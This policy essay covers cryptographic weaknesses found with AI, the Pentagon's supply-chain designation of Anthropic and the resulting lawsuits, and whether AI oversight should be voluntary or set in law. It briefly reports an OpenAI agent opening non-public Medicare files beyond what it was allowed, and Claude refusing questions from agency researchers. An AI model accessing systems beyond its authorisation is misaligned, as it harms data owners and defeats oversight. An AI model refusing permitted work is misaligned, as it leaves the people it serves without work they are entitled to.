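Neither the companies nor the agencies have identified the affected methods. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that RSA, one of the most widely used, was unaffected, according to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Yes, It's a Big Deal* reports that Prince nevertheless advised people to treat as affected everything that relies on RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of methods in use. He may simply have been cautious, since a large quantum computer would break both families anyway.

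Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's guidance as a possible reason to abandon some 256-bit elliptic curves sooner, especially P-256 and Curve25519. The guidance tells operators to remove several methods that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, and accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. But Matishak and Martin point out that it doesn't call any of these methods broken, and that none of the ones it tells operators to remove were approved for national security systems anyway. The list could therefore be old policy repeated with more urgency.

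According to the newsletter's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256. This is somewhat stronger evidence because Google had reportedly been briefed, but both companies may have been reacting to the same guidance as Valsorda.

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI research found new weaknesses in cryptography in use | Confirmed by Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies; the NCSC confirmed a new discovery |
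| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected by them | Stated by both companies |
| RSA is unaffected | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Some 256-bit elliptic curves are affected | Inferred from the NSA's guidance |
| An attacker would need a quantum computer | Unknown; Whitehouse declined to say |
| OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness | Unknown |

The last row matters for the argument about rediscovery. If two companies found the same weakness within months, a Chinese laboratory could plausibly find it soon too. If they found different weaknesses, several methods may be weaker than people thought.

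*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports another result from that autumn, which is easy to confuse with these. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the resources needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA. Keys of that length are left over from older systems, and the usual 2,048-bit keys remain secure against this attack.

### Why 90 days would not be enough

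In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checked certain elliptic-curve certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. The mistake was in Microsoft's code, not the mathematics, so one patch repaired it. When the mathematics is weak, every program that uses it correctly has the same weakness, and everyone has to switch to another method.

A browser can't switch alone, because the website it contacts must support the new method too. The organisations that issue certificates also have to issue new ones. Devices are even harder to switch. Suppose a hospital's infusion pump checks the signature on each software update using code fixed in a chip. If the signature method fails, an attacker could forge an update that the pump accepts. The maker can't safely repair this with an update that relies on the same signature method, so it may have to replace the chip or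 the whole pump.

The US government already had a timetable for this work because of quantum computers. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that a June order gave the most important systems until the end of 2030 to replace the methods that set up encrypted connections, and until the end of 2031 to replace those used for signatures. Other federal systems have until 2035. Some companies now plan to finish much sooner. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

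| Deadline, counted from the 2 December warning | Days |
|---|---:|
| An ordinary 90-day disclosure deadline | 90 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own systems, by 30 June 2027 | 210 |
| Key federal systems, encrypted connections | 1,490 |
| Key federal systems, signatures | 1,855 |

The two companies that found the weaknesses had more money and warning than almost anyone, but even they may need more than twice the time the usual deadline allows. The NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor systems that nobody can fix quickly, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

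Finishing the move doesn't protect everything, because adversaries may already have recorded encrypted messages to read later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. If information must stay secret for *x* years, the switch takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old method in *z* years, some secrets will be exposed when

$$x+y>z$$

If a hospital needs four years to switch encryption methods, a medical record that should stay private for 30 years is safe only if attackers can't break the old method for at least 34 years. For a card number that expires in three years, the old method has to hold for only seven. Signatures are different because a forgery works only while someone still accepts the old method, so a hospital that replaces its signatures before an attack exists loses nothing.

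### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

Withholding the details keeps the attack from people who have the recorded messages or vulnerable targets but don't know the method. It also gives companies time to switch, the reason Prince gave for the delay, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). The case for delay is much stronger here than usual, because publishing wouldn't let anyone install a patch.

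But the secret may be hard to keep. A cap on outgoing data, which can stop a thief from copying a terabyte of model weights, can't stop someone from leaving with the idea behind a proof. Clubic's *L'IA menace-t-elle nos systèmes de chiffrement ?* relays reports in the Financial Times and the New York Times that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research and let only small teams working closely with the agency continue it. OpenAI had reportedly tightened access to such work and warned staff in November against unauthorised use of its internal models on problems that could compromise encryption.

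Telling fewer people the method reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves fewer independent people to look for related weaknesses or check the replacements, and it gives an agency that spies more control over who may look. After the lattice papers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI developers to do nearly the opposite and share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. As a compromise, some of the outside cryptographers who examined drafts of the lattice papers under a confidentiality agreement could examine the secret findings on the same terms.

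Secrecy also hurts defenders. A bank that uses both RSA and elliptic curves but has only one team to replace them doesn't know which to replace first. Many investors didn't know what to believe, and bitcoin fell to a two-year low. Other governments also got unequal treatment. Britain learned about the discovery through classified channels. The European Commission publicly said that it shared the NSA's concerns, Arab News reports, but it didn't say whether it had seen the evidence.

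Officials could reduce these harms by naming the affected methods without revealing how the attack works. The names would help attackers decide where to search, but the NSA's list, Valsorda's analysis and Google's move away from P-256 already make elliptic curves a likely guess. Confirming a correct guess would reveal little more. If the guess is wrong, many organisations are about to replace the wrong methods first, and naming the right ones could prevent that.

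The conflict of interest remains during the wait. The NSA knows about a weakness that will stay in many systems for years, and it has an obvious use for recorded foreign messages. Public accounts of the December findings don't mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Even a formal decision to disclose wouldn't stop the agency from using the weakness in the meantime. The process's charter also allows options between disclosure and secrecy, such as giving advice on protection without revealing the flaw.

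The NSA's advice that everyone switch is some evidence of good faith, because it also alerted the agency's foreign targets. The NSA will eventually lose the chance to read whatever the weakness would have exposed. An agency that cared only about spying would have kept quiet, though that would have been difficult because at least two companies already knew about the weakness and could have published it.

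Developers who report such a flaw have that advantage over people whose software the NSA examines on its own. They can keep it by agreeing on a publication date before they hand over the details, with extensions only for stated reasons. They could also ask for a written promise that the government will use the report only for defence, but the date protects them better because nobody outside the NSA could verify the promise.

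## Is cooperation really voluntary, and should it be?

A developer can decide in advance when it will publish a flaw, but it has much less control over how officials respond when it refuses them. Executive Order 14409 makes early access voluntary, and officials can't use its section on frontier models to require a licence. In the first half of 2026, however, the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and defence contractors, then made the company's newest models unavailable for 18 days. It also limited the release of an OpenAI model that summer. Officials took these steps outside the order, under other laws or without naming one.

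### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, their terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and couldn't change or shut down a copy the military was running.

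In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department.

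Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would either declare it a "supply-chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to the military and the second treated it as essential.

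Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The State Department told its staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Treasury and several other agencies cut ties. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons.

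Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company sued in two courts. The California case concerned section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, which Congress passed in 2010 because it feared foreign suppliers could sabotage military computers. The section defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may subvert a national security system. It also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

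Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. By then the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and Michael's memo based this partly on the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech and hadn't given it a chance to respond first. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

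In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one, applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as covering a supplier that creates a risk without intending harm. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The majority found it reasonable to worry that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

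Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malice. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Since the two laws differ, both readings could be right. But the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that he had excluded a supplier for refusing a contract term. Some of the evidence supports Lin's finding, such as the memo's complaints about the press and Michael's friendly email a day after the designation. The D.C. Circuit's examples of unreliability also look weaker in her account. The refusals it cited seem to have occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic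 had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation in question.

The appeals court's reasoning could apply to AI developers other than Anthropic. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it significant that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates that change how it behaves. Every developer trains its models and can update them. A filter that stops a model from writing exploits could also make the model count as unreliable if it blocked a military hacker. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials from both parties' administrations warn that developers will hesitate to build in safeguards if a safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them designated a supply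 chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

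### Banned and in demand

Some agencies wanted Anthropic's models throughout the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began using Mythos Preview in April, while the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. The NSA is part of the department that had designated Anthropic, but according to Defense One, the NSA obtained exceptions that let it keep working with the company.

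After Lin's August ruling, the Pentagon maintained that the ban still applied. Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He could say so because the second designation was still in force. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to moving its classified work to other companies' models. But by mid-October it had not posted the formal exclusion order that would apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe, so contractors couldn't be sure what they had to remove.

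Civilian agencies had more freedom. The General Services Administration restored Anthropic to its marketplace after the March injunction. By 1 December Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud service for the US government, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Booz Allen, a large government contractor, said one analyst with Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. Booz Allen takes part in Anthropic's programme, but its claim helps explain why agencies wanted access.

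### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected defenders and Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, probably because it could not quickly check every user's citizenship.

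Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. De Mooy calls it a nineteen-day shutdown, which is correct if one counts both the first and last days.

The order was an export control, though Harris and Cho don't identify the statute behind it. Commerce usually relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under American export rules, giving a foreign citizen controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States. It is less clear how this rule applies to a customer who sends questions to a model but never receives its weights. A company would find such an order hard to challenge, because the 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency decisions, which Lin partly relied on. The company could still argue that the order was unconstitutional.

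Defense One reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. One department had taken this hacking tool away from an agency that defends military networks, ten days after an executive order meant to get such tools to defenders. Hospitals and banks that had built services on Fable 5 also learned that a government decision could shut those services down without warning.

The same summer, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group of approved organisations for two weeks, and then to the public in July. De Mooy found no published criteria for joining that group and no rule about when the waiting period began, what could extend it or what would happen when it ended. She concludes that officials had no legal basis and relied on pressure, and that developers probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them.

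| Step | Legal power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies, 27 February | None named in the announcement | Blocked by the California court |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, 27 February | Section 3252, which doesn't allow such a ban, according to Lin | Blocked by the California court |
| First designation, 3 March | Section 3252 | Cancelled by the California court |
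| Second designation, 3 March | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Upheld; on 20 November the rehearing request was still undecided |
| Restriction of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | Commerce's export-control powers | Lifted on 30 June |
| Two-week limit on GPT-5.6 | None published | Ended with the public release in July |

### Do developers comply out of fear?

Pentagon contracts alone give the government little leverage, since Anthropic's was worth at most $100 million a year. A designation can cost a developer far more because it also affects other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and that over a hundred business customers had asked what the designation meant for them. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing, and in April the D.C. Circuit called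 the financial risk "relatively contained". But even a small chance of such a loss could influence whether a developer cooperates.

Suppose that a developer is deciding whether to delay a release at officials' request. If the delay costs *C*, a full set of punitive measures would cost *L*, and refusal has a probability *p* of provoking them, the developer saves money by agreeing whenever

$$C < pL$$

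A month's delay cost about $118 million in the earlier example of a developer with Anthropic's revenue. If *L* is $3 billion, one possible meaning of "multiple billions", the developer should agree to the delay if it thinks the chance of punishment is above about 4%. After February 2026, few developers could have been confident that the chance was lower. So officials may not need to threaten anyone, and a developer's agreement is weak evidence that it wanted to take part.

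Still, fear can't explain all of the cooperation. OpenAI was already offering its hacking models to selected users in April, before the order existed, so it might have released GPT-5.6 in stages anyway. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at great risk and continued to brief officials on Mythos while suing the government. It may have wanted to improve relations, but it had also said publicly that the model was too dangerous to release without preparation.

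The government depends on developers too. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he threatened the company, and the Pentagon wanted up to six months to replace Claude. But the government depends mostly on the industry as a whole. Harris and Cho report that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Officials can replace one developer with another, with some difficulty, but a developer has no alternative to the American government. A single company therefore has good reason to be afraid, though the government would be in serious trouble if several refused together.

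OpenAI's experience suggests that the Pentagon could tolerate limits like Anthropic's. In July OpenAI said its defence contracts barred the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contracts may have qualifications that this summary omits, and the companies may have asked for different roles in deciding exceptions. The Pentagon had objected to an Anthropic proposal that, by Michael's account, would have required officers to phone the company for permission in real time. But if the terms are as similar as OpenAI's description suggests, the Pentagon treated two developers in opposite ways when they had asked for nearly the same thing.

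### Why a government wants these powers

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military can't plan around a product that may refuse a lawful order. He accepts that courts may review national security decisions and that companies may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking on critical military work while reserving control over lawful uses, because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not the head of an AI company.

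Governments also sometimes need to act before anyone can hold a hearing. If a supplier's engineer turned out to be a foreign spy, a month's notice would give the spy time to do more damage. A voluntary scheme also can't stop a developer that won't cooperate. If Heron's developer ignored a serious warning from the NSA and released the model anyway, officials would need some compulsory power, and export controls may be the only one available quickly enough.

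These are good reasons to have emergency powers, but they don't justify everything officials did in February. The Pentagon could have ended the risk of a refusal in the middle of an operation by no longer buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Barring contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military, did nothing more to keep soldiers safe. The record before Lin doesn't show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered.

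The June order is harder to judge. The shutdown may have reduced a real danger, since Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had unusual hacking ability and Fable 5 returned with additional filters. But Commerce published no test result or threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified switching the models off for everyone.

### The case for staying voluntary

Voluntary schemes are quick to set up and change. Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design a framework, which they can revise without a vote. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission couldn't enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. A threshold that seems sensible when legislators write it may cover the wrong models two years later.

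Developers may also say more when an admission can't lead to a fine. OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical abilities a day after its staff reached that conclusion. If the announcement had triggered legal duties, the company might have waited for its lawyers, or looked less hard for the abilities. Informal contact lets an engineer phone an official about a problem before fully understanding it, which is often when the information is most useful.

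This argument depends on trust, which the Anthropic dispute has damaged. Michael's case against the company relied partly on what its leaders had said in negotiations and on a question one executive had asked a military software supplier. Another developer might decide to tell the government less about what its model can't safely do. A law protecting such disclosures could encourage more candour than an informal promise would.

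Opponents of regulation also fear licensing, under which a developer would need permission before every release. Licensing could keep out small companies that lack the money for a long wait, and officials could use it against a developer they dislike, much as Hegseth used the designation. But a law could require developers to report incidents or undergo audits and still let them decide whether to release.

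### What a law could add

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery, like the one in new US civilian contracts, would have brought the warning at least one week earlier, and perhaps more than five weeks earlier. In that time, Australian officials could have checked what the agent had read and closed the route it used. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the weeks or months before OpenAI noticed. For that, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and review the logs promptly.

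American rules fit the incident poorly. The contract clause protects US government data, and early access under Executive Order 14409 covers models before their release to partners, but the harm here came from an agent in operation. A law for such cases should require notice to the owner of the affected system, in any country, because a report to Washington alone might not reach the people who need to act.

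Law could also put developers on equal terms. If a statute defined which limits a supplier may place on military use, the same rules would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI. Published criteria for delaying a model would help both its developer and its customers plan for a delay.

Protection from arbitrary treatment is harder to write into law. Section 3252 already required consultation, a written finding and notice to Congress, yet Hegseth announced the designation before meeting these requirements, and the government later conceded procedural errors. Anthropic got its injunction 17 days after suing, which is fast for a court. At that speed, a company that sued over the June export order on the day it arrived would have won only one day before Commerce lifted the order. An appeal is therefore useful in such cases only if a decision is required within days.

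De Mooy wants officials to give written reasons for any restriction, tell the developer how to get it lifted, and allow an appeal to another government authority. If the reviewers failed to report on their work, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end their powers unless Congress renewed them. Unlike most proposals for regulating AI, hers would bind the government. Appeals would still need a short deadline, and the body hearing them would have to be independent of the officials who ordered the restriction.

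### The options side by side

Nobody has to choose between the present system and licensing, because several arrangements fall in between:

| Arrangement | Who is bound | What they must show or do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; developers choose to take part | Give early access to a covered model | Nobody |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies, by their own promise | Keep internal controls and hire outside auditors | Nobody, in law |
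| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill in August 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Publish information, undergo independent audits and test security | Nobody unless it becomes law |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in August 2026 | The Commerce Department | Tell Congress about serious incidents reported to it | Nobody unless it becomes law |
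| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Answer questions and give access for evaluations | The European Commission, through fines and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. The accord covers most of the leading American developers and needed no vote in Congress, but a company can leave or do the minimum without breaking any law. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client. Illinois has its own audit law. Whether audits help will depend less on whether they are compulsory than on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may examine and who reads the result.

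Of the two bills, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act comes closer to replacing the accord, because it would make independent audits compulsory. The AI Incident Reporting Act, as De Mooy describes it, deals with what officials do after they receive a report, so it would have helped with the Medicare incident only if something else had made OpenAI report sooner.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's written answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk from one of the most capable models. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk or, if necessary, to restrict or withdraw the model.

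The EU could therefore force a model off the market, much as Commerce did in June, but it would have to follow published steps. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. This protects developers much better than anything in the American cases, but it is slower. If Heron were helping criminals attack hospitals, a procedure that takes several months would need an emergency route, with a full hearing soon afterwards.

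### Where the companies stand

The developers themselves have asked for some binding rules. OpenAI supports federal testing of advanced models, possibly by CAISI. In October it told California's governor that it would accept annual independent audits and a requirement for "effective shutdown controls", Broadband Breakfast reports. It also wants legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it tests its models, a suit the company called unfair.

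On 30 November Amodei called for governments to set rules for the most capable systems and require matching protection before their release, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*. He also proposed that developers wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Trade groups representing many technology companies supported Anthropic in court, mainly because their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process.

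Large developers can gain from regulation because they can afford audits that a small competitor can't. But they also have a more respectable reason to want it, which is that taking precautions alone can put them behind their competitors. In the same announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security. He put the American lead over Chinese developers at six to twelve months, so six weeks is about 12% to 23% of it. American competitors, which he thinks are only a few months apart, could use those weeks to overtake Anthropic. A law that required the same precautions of all of them would remove that disadvantage, though it wouldn't affect Chinese developers that don't sell in the United States.
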